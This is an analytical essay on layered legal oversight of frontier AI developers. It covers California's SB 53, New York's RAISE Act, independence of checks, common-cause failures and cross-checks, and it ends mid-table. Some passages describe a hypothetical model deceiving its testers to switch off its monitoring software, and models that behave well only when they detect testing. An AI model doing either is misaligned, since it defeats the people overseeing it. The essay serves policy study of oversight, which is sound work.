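# Layered oversight of AI developers: when overlapping requirements catch evasion and when they fail

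## What layered oversight of AI developers is, and the argument for it

Layered oversight of AI developers means that several separate checks apply to the same company. A developer may have to publish an account of how it manages severe risks, report serious incidents to the state, leave its employees free to warn the authorities and, in some places, admit outside auditors. Most of these duties took effect in 2025 or 2026 or will take effect in January 2027, and the heaviest apply to the few companies that train the largest models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Supporters argue that when a company games one requirement, another will expose it.

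Suppose a developer's staff run a test designed to provoke bad behaviour in a new model before its release, and find that the model sometimes deceives them in order to switch off the software that monitors it. The developer then leaves this finding out of its published report on the model. In California the omission would probably be unlawful. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's act on frontier AI, requires a large developer to publish with each new model a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a material risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. A member of the public who reads the report sees only what the developer included, so someone else would have to notice the omission.

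The staff who ran the test already know what it found. If their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, SB 53 forbids the company to retaliate against them for telling the state's attorney general. Most of a company's workforce falls outside that group, which *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes to late amendments, but other employees keep the protection that California law gives to anyone who reports a violation. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential filings, normally gets a summary every three months of the risks the company has found in its own internal use of its models. Officials there could compare the summary with the published report, though the act doesn't require them to. An outside evaluator might also have run a similar test, if the developer hired one. The act requires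 the developer only to describe its approach to third-party assessment and disclose how far outsiders took part. After release, a customer or researcher might find the same behaviour and report it to the state.

None of these routes is sure to work. The developer writes both the quarterly summary and the public report, and can leave the finding out of both. Journalists cannot compare the two, because the summary is exempt from California's public records law. The developer also does not have to file an incident report with the state, because a model's deception of its developer counts as a critical safety incident only when it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

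A *layer* is one oversight requirement together with whoever checks compliance with it. The duty to publish a model report and the duty to file quarterly summaries are therefore separate layers, even though the same act imposes both. An *overseer* is anyone who checks a developer, such as a regulator, auditor, evaluator, employee, journalist or watchdog group. *Evasion* means deliberately defeating the purpose of a requirement, either by breaking it or by meeting only its letter. For example, a developer breaks the rule if it cuts a required finding from its model report. It meets only the letter of the rule if it drafts its safety framework (its published account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks) so narrowly that nobody has to assess the behaviour in question. A *gap* is conduct that a layer ought to prevent or reveal but does not. The *miss rate* is the probability that a given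 layer fails to detect a given evasion.

The law distinguishes evasion from accidental failure to some extent. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer may also redact trade secrets or security-sensitive details if it keeps the full text for five years and describes the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy and security permit. A missing passage alone is therefore weak evidence of evasion.

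A layer's record against honest mistakes may overstate how well it will work against a company that has studied it. Suppose an auditor reads 20 of a company's 100 test logs each quarter. If a careless employee misfiles one log at random, the auditor has an 80 per cent chance of missing it. If the company knows in advance which 20 logs the auditor will read, it can put a damaging result among the other 80, where the auditor is certain to miss it.

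### The layers at the end of 2026

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and applies its heavier duties only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) uses the same two thresholds, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that its broad duties lacked specificity, and Senate Bill 8828 then amended the act to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

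New York has gone further in building an institution to check developers. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's financial regulator, will run the RAISE Act, and large developers must register with it by 1 January 2027. A research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. As in California, members of the public may report a critical safety incident themselves, according to the wording reproduced by IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 resembles both acts but also requires independent safety compliance audits, which neither of them does.

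The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says the chapter requires public disclosures about training data and copyright policy, and disclosures to governments and companies further down the supply chain on subjects including risk mitigation. The closest US federal counterpart is a voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

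| Instrument | Duty | What it can reveal | Who checks | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California): published documents | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Risk thresholds, summaries of tests, extent of outside evaluation | Any reader; the attorney general | January 2026 |
| SB 53: confidential filings | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; summarise risks from internal use, normally each quarter | Incidents and internal risks that the public does not see | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
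| SB 53: whistleblower protection | No retaliation against covered employees; an anonymous internal channel at large developers | Facts that staff know and the company has not disclosed | Attorney general; federal authorities; the company's own officers and directors | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Register; publish a framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours; summarise internal-use risks | Much the same as in California, with earlier news of incidents | DIGIT, with the Binghamton centre; the attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
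| SB 315 (Illinois) | Duties similar to those in California and New York, plus independent audits | Whether a company's practice complies with its safety duties | Independent auditors | Start of 2027 |
| SB 813 (California) | Framework for independent verification organisations | Safety and risk of the models that they assess | The verification organisations | Signed; agencies are fast-tracking it |
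| AB 1405 (California) | State registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity | Who the auditors are and whether they meet the standards | The state | Signed; agencies are fast-tracking it |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Disclose training data in summary, copyright policy and risk mitigation | How developers build models and handle their risks | European Commission, through its AI Office | August 2025 |
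| White House accord | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | How well a company's own controls work | The auditor and the board committee | Signed September 2026; voluntary |

There are fewer independent checks on a company than rows in the table. A developer can publish the same safety framework for California and New York, so anything it omits is missing in both states. The two California laws on auditors apply to the auditors themselves, so they improve a layer only where another rule or contract brings in an auditor.

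California may soon set baseline standards for AI and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for this on 18 November 2026, Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the recommendations would also let the state license auditors and perhaps assign them to companies, cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. None of this is law yet, as Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an episode that argues for the plan. The legislature returns on 7 December.

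### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes largely from the California Report, which Newsom requested in September 2024, the same month he vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues published the report in June 2025. They do not endorse a particular bill, and they present their principles as a package under the motto "trust but verify".

Advocates of layered oversight argue that governments have to rely on developers for much of their good evidence about AI models, because developers know more about their models than anyone else. But developers disclose little voluntarily. In 2024 an index of transparency among major developers gave them an average score of 34 per cent for openness about training data, 31 per cent for risk mitigation and 15 per cent for the effects of their models once in use. Advocates therefore want disclosure to be compulsory, and much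 of it public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from a technology.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure alone is not enough, because a company can distort what it discloses. Their main evidence comes from the history of the tobacco and energy industries. Tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about whether smoking was harmful, while their own research confirmed that it was. ExxonMobil researchers modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that someone independent has to verify what companies claim, but they say they do not attribute the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers.

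Outside evaluators are also useful because even an honest developer does not know everything about its models. Thousands of people are willing to test models, with a wider range of backgrounds than any company's staff and without commercial ties to it. Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has chosen not to disclose, and incident reports cover harm that has occurred despite every precaution. In brief, the argument for layered oversight is that once the public can see safety practices and outsiders have verified them, a company that deviates will stand out and attract scrutiny.

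The historical cases show convincingly that a company with private knowledge of a danger may mislead the public for decades. They are weaker evidence that a second, independent check would have stopped it, because independent checks existed in both the tobacco and oil industries and for a long time led to little action. Outside researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. The first federal measure, in 1966, was a single line of warning on the packet, and the states did not reach their major settlement with the tobacco companies until 1998. ExxonMobil's internal projections likewise agreed with those of academic scientists, so outsiders had the facts in that case too.

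*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how the approach works in practice. It presents SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma: AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong policy, but delay may leave the public exposed. The act is meant to produce evidence on which lawmakers can base later rules. Much depends on choices the statute leaves open, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed a safety framework has to be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The report also calls for California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

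Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California Report and co-wrote Carnegie's, now works at the AI developer Anthropic, and another Carnegie co-author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

Carnegie writes that the approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim. By contrast, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the act holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and so depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the statute supports this criticism. It gives officials documents to read and the attorney general a right to sue, but it does not send inspectors or auditors into companies to check whether the documents are true. California has so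 far legislated for trust in more detail than for verification, which may explain why the November recommendations focus so heavily on auditors.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that layers expose evasion sounds like one idea, but it rests on five:

1. The layers' gaps do not coincide.
2. Evading one layer leaves a discrepancy that an overseer at another layer can see.
3. Whoever sees the discrepancy reports it.
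4. The report leads to a sanction (any cost that follows because somebody found a violation) larger than the gain from the evasion.
5. No cheaper route escapes every layer.

If all five hold, a company does not benefit from evasion, and one that understands its own interests will comply. The claim that layers expose evasion depends only on the first three, while the stronger claim that they deter it depends on all five.

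If the invented developer can delete the test result from the internal assessment used for both its public report and its quarterly summary, the two layers have the same gap and the second adds nothing. Even layers with different gaps can miss the evasion. An auditor who examines only the company's computer security has different blind spots from a reader of the model report, but will never learn of the missing result because nothing in the security audit would reveal it. For another overseer to catch the evasion, it must leave some trace where that overseer is looking.

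Someone who sees the trace must then act on it. An evaluator who notices the omission may say nothing for fear of losing the next contract, and an official may take no action on a report. California's attorney general does sometimes act. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over its AI agents' intrusion into another company's servers, alleging among other things that its safety promises were deceptive; OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

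These uncertainties multiply. Let *d* be the probability that some overseer sees the discrepancy, *r* the probability that this overseer reports it, and *s* the probability that a report ends in a sanction of size *F*. A company that weighs only expected costs will refrain from an evasion worth *G* if

*d* × *r* × *s* × *F* > *G*.

In an illustrative case, the probability of detection is 0.9 and the probabilities of reporting and punishment are 0.5 each. The combined probability is 0.225, so the sanction must be about 4.4 times the gain from evasion to offset it. The fourth premise requires only that the sanction exceed the gain, which is enough only when detection, reporting and punishment are all close to certain. In this case, effort is better spent on reporting than on new layers. New layers that raise detection from 0.9 to 0.99 reduce the necessary sanction only to about 4 times the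 gain, while raising the probability of a report from 0.5 to 0.9, without any new layer, reduces it to about 2.5 times.

The inequality also has to hold for every way of obtaining the same gain, so the argument needs its premise about easier routes. A developer that wants to avoid the delay or embarrassment a finding would cause can omit the finding from a report, but it can also decide not to run the test. Then there is no result to omit, no discrepancy between documents, and nothing for an employee to disclose except that the test did not happen. If no layer checks which tests a company chooses to run, the other four premises can all be true of omitted results and the danger can still go unreported.

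## Independence: how much each further layer adds

The first of the five premises was that the layers' gaps do not coincide. If so, protection grows quickly as layers are added, even if each layer is mediocre. But if one fact can defeat several layers at once, the later ones add almost nothing. A regulator cannot tell which situation it is in by counting the layers.

### The product rule and the common cause

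If layers fail independently, meaning that a miss at one does not change the chance of a miss at another, the probability that they all miss an evasion is the product of their miss rates. Three layers that each miss 30 per cent of evasions jointly miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent, and a fourth lowers the figure to 0.8 per cent. Under this assumption, a government can use several unremarkable auditors instead of one excellent one.

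A *common cause* is a single fact that makes several layers fail together. One example is a developer's deletion of a test result from the internal assessment behind both its public report and its quarterly summary. Let *c* be the probability of such an event, and keep each layer's overall miss rate at *m*. In the remaining cases each layer misses independently with probability *q*, where

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q* = *m*,

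and all *n* layers miss with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ.

With *m* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.1, *q* is about 0.22. Three layers then jointly miss about 11 per cent of evasions, four times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer lowers this only to about 10 per cent, and adding more layers cannot lower it below 10 per cent.

| Number of layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with a 10% common cause | Of the evasions that reach the last layer, share it also misses (with the common cause) |
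|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% | 48% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.2% | 93% |

The last column shows why the later layers add so little. An evasion that has passed three layers is probably one that the common cause protects. The fourth layer would catch 70 per cent of evasions on its own, but it catches only 7 per cent of those that the other three have missed. How well a layer works alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it would add to an existing system.

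Reducing the common cause of failure is usually better than adding layers. If *c* falls from 10 to 5 per cent and each layer still misses 30 per cent overall, three layers jointly miss 6.7 per cent, which is less than any number of layers could achieve with *c* at 10 per cent. Making each layer more accurate without reducing *c* has hardly any effect: if each layer's overall miss rate falls from 30 to 20 per cent but *c* stays at 10 per cent, three layers still jointly miss 10.1 per cent.

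How much the difference matters depends on the purpose of the layers. For deterrence, a joint miss rate of 11 per cent instead of 2.7 per cent is a modest loss. It lowers the probability of detection from about 0.97 to 0.89, which a sanction about 9 per cent larger would offset. But if the purpose is to find dangerous models before they do damage, four times as many go unnoticed, and fines imposed afterwards cannot make up for that.

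### The weakest route

These figures assume that every evasion has to pass every layer. In practice, a company can often choose among several routes to the same result, each with a different set of layers. A company that knows the system will choose the route with the highest joint miss rate, unless that route's other drawbacks are too great.

Suppose there are four ways to conceal a dangerous behaviour in a model. Three of them each face three independent layers, which together miss 2.7 per cent of attempts. The fourth faces a single layer, which misses 30 per cent. An informed evader would choose the fourth, so the effective miss rate is 30 per cent, however many layers guard the other three. A regulator who estimated the miss rate from honest mistakes, spread evenly over all four, would get about 9.5 per cent and think the system about three times as good as it is.

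A developer might, for instance, hide the behaviour in a model that it sells, where an outside evaluator, the customers and the readers of the model report could each notice it. Or it might keep the model for its own researchers, and in a simplified case only the quarterly summary to the state could then reveal the behaviour. Stricter auditing of the public reports would not make this second route any harder. The company would forgo the revenue from selling the model, so the route is attractive only if internal use is valuable enough, which may well be the case for a company that uses its models to build better ones.

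A new layer therefore helps most on the evasion route that the fewest layers cover, because all evasion goes undetected on a route with no layers. Legislators often find it easier to add a layer elsewhere. In California and New York, most of the duties already apply to public documents.

### Twenty-seven programmers who never spoke

In the 1980s, software engineers were already relying on *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 used a two-program variant to control its slats and flaps. The promised gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently, so engineers needed to know how often separate teams' programs would fail together without anyone intending it.

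Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for every student so that the screening would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

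Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and six of those never failed. But according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program. In a preliminary analysis, each of these appeared in programs from both universities, so common teaching could not explain the shared faults.

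The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do. This omission made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and that different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct.

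Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. One objection is that the programmers were students, not professionals. However, the most experienced real-time programmer among them, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a version with several of the shared faults. Later experiments found much lower error rates, as Shape of Code notes. The original programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, so the result may not hold for large systems.

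It does hold for AI programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents in 69 combinations of agent software, underlying model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the screening. On a million cases, two or more of them failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Among pairs of programs from different agent systems that both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs mistakenly calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

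Redundancy still helped in both experiments. Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote, which lowered the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst programs. The highest count fell from 10,469 to 419, but the count at the 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419. Voting removed errors made by only one program but left shared errors in place, much as the joint miss rate in the table stops falling at 10 per cent.

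Overseers differ from programs that vote, because a single overseer who notices an evasion may be enough. But how often they fail together matters in both cases, and the experiments count against the first premise, because separate employers, separate offices and a ban on talking did not produce independent errors. Nobody in these experiments chose inputs to defeat the programs, whereas a company that wants to evade oversight can look for the points where overseers tend to fail.

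### Making the layers differ

In 1985, two engineers, Eckhardt and Lee, explained why work done separately can still fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain Eckhardt and Lee's model using a nuclear plant with two safety channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. This arrangement resembles oversight more closely than voting does, because the system fails only if both channels miss the danger.

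Let θ be the probability that a channel built by some given method fails on a particular demand. It is high for difficult demands and low for easy ones. Even if two teams work so separately that their chances of failure are independent on every single demand, the probability that both fail on a demand drawn at random is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the product rule. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every demand is equally hard. Assuming independence therefore underestimates joint failure in any realistic case, even if the teams share no data and have no contact.

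In oversight, for example, half of all evasions might be easy to spot, with a miss rate of 10 per cent, and half hard, with a miss rate of 50 per cent. Each layer then misses 30 per cent on average. Two such layers together miss 1 per cent of the easy evasions and 25 per cent of the hard ones. That is 13 per cent overall, compared with 9 per cent under the product rule. The difference of four percentage points is the variance of the miss rate across evasions. A company that chooses a hard evasion has a 25 per cent chance of escaping both layers.

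Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams have to use different methods, an approach known as forced diversity. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the probability of joint failure becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, unlike the variance, can be negative. This happens when evasions that are hard for one method to catch tend to be easy for the other, and the two together then do better than independent layers would. Suppose two layers each miss 30 per cent on average, but the first misses 10 per cent of one kind of evasion and 50 per cent of the other, and the second does the reverse. Together they miss 5 per cent of each kind. If both layers instead missed 50 per cent of the same kind, each would be just as accurate on average, but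 a company could choose that kind and get past both 25 per cent of the time. Littlewood extended the result from software to redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

According to the theory, a legislature with a limited number of methods does best to spread the layers as evenly as possible across them, provided that one success is enough and the methods are equally good. In California, the model report and the quarterly summary use the same method, since in both the company describes its own tests and an outsider reads the description. A third document of this kind would use that method again, whereas a protected employee who saw the test, or an evaluator who runs a new one, uses a different method.

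Littlewood and colleagues describe limits to this advice. They currently see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. When Littlewood and Miller computed the correlation from the data of the 1986 experiment, it was positive, and the one negative value came from an artificial case. If a new method is much less accurate than the old one, two layers of the old method may also jointly miss less than one layer of each, however different the methods are. Given equally good layers, different methods should still do better than the same method twice, but one has to measure how much better.

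### Correlated failures in AI alignment

The same question arises for the techniques that developers use to make AI models behave as intended. Developers often describe their approach as *defence in depth*, meaning they use several protections, each of which should hold if the others fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out how much the benefit depends on the protections failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together.

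Dung and Mai judged whether each of seven techniques was threatened by each of seven conditions under which a technique might fail. One condition is that a model pretends during training to share its developers' goals. Another is that judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it. Their judgments rest on arguments from the literature, not experiments.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way developers now train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, a variant uses another AI model to do the rating, and weak-to-strong generalisation lets a less capable supervisor train a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions, so a developer that uses all three is still exposed to those five. By their assessment, debate, in which two models argue before a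 human judge, shares only one vulnerability with representation engineering, which alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, so using both leaves only one condition uncovered.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. A count of shared weaknesses does not measure the probability of failure, because a condition counts as a weakness if it creates any non-negligible chance of failure, whether 2 per cent or 90. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose model, or that developers can combine it with their current methods.

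Dung and Mai left safety evaluations and governance controls out of the comparison, so their table does not apply to laws such as SB 53. They consider these measures promising additions because the measures differ so much from the techniques in the study. The reasoning behind the table applies better to such laws. The three similar techniques share weaknesses because they rely on the same training process, and they are popular because they are easy to add to it. Disclosure duties appeal to legislators for a similar reason, since a company can produce a second report from the records it used for the first. In both cases, the layers that are easiest to add are the most likely to fail together.

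One of the technical weaknesses can also defeat governance directly. If a model behaves well whenever it can tell that it is being tested, the developer's tests, an outside evaluator's tests and the published report may all indicate that the model is safe, and every overseer who relies on them will be wrong at once. This common cause of failure can arise even if everyone at the company is honest.

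### Overseers who rely on each other

So far we have assumed that adding a layer doesn't change the miss rates of the others. But an overseer who knows that others are checking may check less carefully, which can cancel the benefit of the extra layer. For example, one overseer who misses 30 per cent of cases does about as well as two independent overseers who each miss 55 per cent, or three who each miss 67 per cent.

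After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, since an additional guard is also an additional insider who might help a thief or turn on colleagues. The second is social shirking, where each guard leaves the work to the rest. The third is overcompensation, where people take greater risks because they feel safer. An AI company might similarly release a more dangerous model because several outsiders had looked at it.

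Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of a generic security system and added guards one by one. The results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can show that an effect follows from its assumptions, but not how large the effect is at a real plant. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, accepts the warning and adds other ways that expanding a guard force can go wrong, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. But he stresses, as Sagan acknowledges, that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

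The political scientist Michael Ting modelled shirking in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003). In his model, a politician can give the same task to more than one agency, and each agency decides how much effort to make. Agencies that want the task done have a reason to leave it to each other, because they benefit whoever does it. Redundancy can therefore do harm when the agencies share the politician's aims, and is more useful when they don't. Similarly, conscientious regulators who care only that somebody catches the evasion may be the most tempted to rely on each other. If one regulator already catches 70 per cent of evasions, a second regulator's work makes a difference only in the remaining 30 per cent. The temptation is weaker if each regulator gets credit for what it finds itself, or blame for what it misses.

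The best field evidence comes from a children's hospital. Many such hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before the first one gives it. Westbrook and colleagues, in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards. The observers recorded how each check took place, and a reviewer who did not know how the drugs had been checked compared the doses with the patients' records to find errors.

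The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The second nurse checked independently in only 36 of these (1 per cent). In 3,296 (92.5 per cent), the first nurse passed on information that could influence the second, such as the result of a dose calculation, which the researchers call a "primed" check. Where a check was compulsory, double-checking was not statistically significantly associated with errors. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

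For the other 1,577 doses a second check was optional, and nurses chose to make one in 416 cases. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower in these cases, with an interval from 5 to 46 per cent. Voluntary checks may work because people take them seriously, but nurses decided when to ask for help, so the doses or the nurses may have differed in other ways. The study had too few independent checks to show whether they would have worked. It does show that when a rule requires two checks, the second can almost always be just a confirmation of the first. An auditor who receives the developer's summary of a test before looking at the data is in much the same position as the second nurse.

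### How much a full set of overseers detects

This leaves open how well a mature system of overlapping checks performs against deliberate evasion, which is hard to measure because some evasions are never found. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected.

Large US companies have many overseers, including auditors, the securities regulator, stock analysts, journalists, investors who profit if a share price falls, and their own employees. In 2002 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the existing accounts carefully, and investors and the press were also suspicious. Frauds that had begun earlier became much more likely to be exposed at these companies than at companies with other auditors.

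Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared Andersen's former clients with other companies. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than the others, any excess of exposed frauds among them would reflect the extra scrutiny. Suppose, with invented figures, that frauds came to light at 9 per cent of former Andersen clients and 3 per cent of other companies. The usual overseers would then be finding at most a third of the frauds. The researchers estimated that the actual share was roughly a third. They also estimated that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 14 per cent.

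The estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been typical. The researchers found little sign that they were more dishonest than other companies, but Enron was a client, so doubt is reasonable. If the clients were more dishonest, the normal detection rate would be higher than a third. There is also likely an error in the other direction, because the extra scrutiny cannot have uncovered every fraud. The frauds it missed would make the normal rate lower than a third.

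A joint miss rate of two thirds is hard to reconcile with the product rule. If six kinds of overseer worked independently, each would have to miss about 93 per cent of frauds to produce that rate. Either each overseer is very weak, or they fail together, or some notice a fraud and keep quiet, as an auditor who depends on the client for fees might. The estimate does not show which of these explanations hold, because it includes only frauds that became public.

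Financial auditors also have advantages that overseers of AI safety lack. Accounting has agreed standards, cash leaves records at banks, and US law has required audits of listed companies since the 1930s. There is no obvious reason to expect a new system of AI oversight, with younger standards and fewer experienced staff, to do better than a third. However, only a handful of companies train the largest models, so overseers can give each one far more attention than any one of the thousands of listed companies typically receives.

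### Common causes in AI oversight

Nobody has measured how often the layers around AI developers fail together. But at least three common causes are likely.

The most important is *company-supplied data*. The developer writes the model report, the quarterly summary, most incident reports and the safety framework that New York's reviewers will start from. Even an independent auditor in Illinois will probably spend much of the time on the company's logs. If a result never enters those records, all these layers will miss it, and adding more documents or readers will not help. Only people with their own evidence, such as employees, customers and evaluators who run new tests, might still notice.

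Even those evaluators may depend on *company-controlled access*. A developer can decide which version of a model they see, for how many days, with which safeguards switched on, and whether they may read the model's intermediate reasoning. Three evaluators working under the same restrictions can all miss the same problem, even if they never speak to each other. If the company withholds the version in which a problem appears, each will truthfully report finding nothing, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. Rules that let the overseer choose what to examine, without notice, would reduce this shared dependence, whereas hiring a fourth evaluator on the same terms would not.

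The third is the *small pool of experts*. Few people can judge the safety of the most advanced models. They tend to know each other, use the same tests and move between companies, research groups and government, as two co-authors of the Carnegie report have done. Experts who learned from the same colleagues may agree on which dangers are worth testing for, and so leave the same ones untested. This can happen without anyone acting improperly, just as the 27 programmers had nothing to gain from the mistakes they shared. Overseers who use AI tools for part of the reading could add to the problem, because in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, coding agents built on different vendors' systems made the same errors.

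Data on the size of these effects will be slow to come. If two layers each miss 30 per cent of evasions, measuring the effects means distinguishing a joint miss rate of 9 per cent from one of 14.4 per cent. Even 100 known evasions would barely be enough, because chance alone would typically move the observed rate by about three percentage points. AI oversight will probably not produce 100 confirmed evasions for years. The count would also omit evasions that every layer missed.

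Regulators will therefore have to examine the system's design for shared causes of failure. Knight and Leveson recommended something similar for software. They noted that hardware engineers search systematically for ways in which several components could fail at once, and then change the design, rather than relying on chance to provide diversity. Regulators applying this to an AI law would ask, for each pair of layers, what single act by the company would defeat both. If one employee could do so by deleting one file, the two layers should count as one until somebody outside the company holds a copy.

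## Cross-checks: how one requirement exposes a gap in another

A record held outside the company helps only if somebody compares it with what the company has said. The second premise was that evading one layer leaves a discrepancy that an overseer at another layer can see. A *cross-check* compares information from two layers about the same fact. Tax officials make one when they compare the wages on a worker's tax return with those on the employer's payroll report.

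A cross-check can expose evasion only under four conditions:

- Both layers describe the same fact. A payroll report shows what the worker earned in the job, but not the rent that the worker collects from a lodger.
- The evader does not control the second record. If workers filled in the payroll reports themselves, the two figures would agree and prove nothing.
- The records cover the same time. An outside test of the version of a model on sale in August is weak evidence about a report on the version released in June.
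- Somebody has both records and the job of comparing them.

California's public model reports and quarterly summaries fail this test, because the developer writes both and no official has to compare them. An outside evaluator's results from testing the same model would be a much better second record, if somebody compared them with the company's.

Even a good cross-check does not show which record is wrong. An employer can mistype a salary, and an evaluator can make a mistake in a test, so someone still has to investigate the discrepancy.

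### Which evasions leave a trace

A regulator can look for gaps by listing kinds of evasion in rows and layers of oversight in columns, then marking in each cell whether that layer would hold evidence that contradicts the company's account. The table does this for a simplified version of California's rules. The entries are judgments based on the law, not measurements.

| Evasion | Published documents | Confidential filings | Employees | Outside evaluator | Customers and the public |
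|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a damaging test result out of every document | No | No | Yes | If it runs a similar test | Sometimes, after release |
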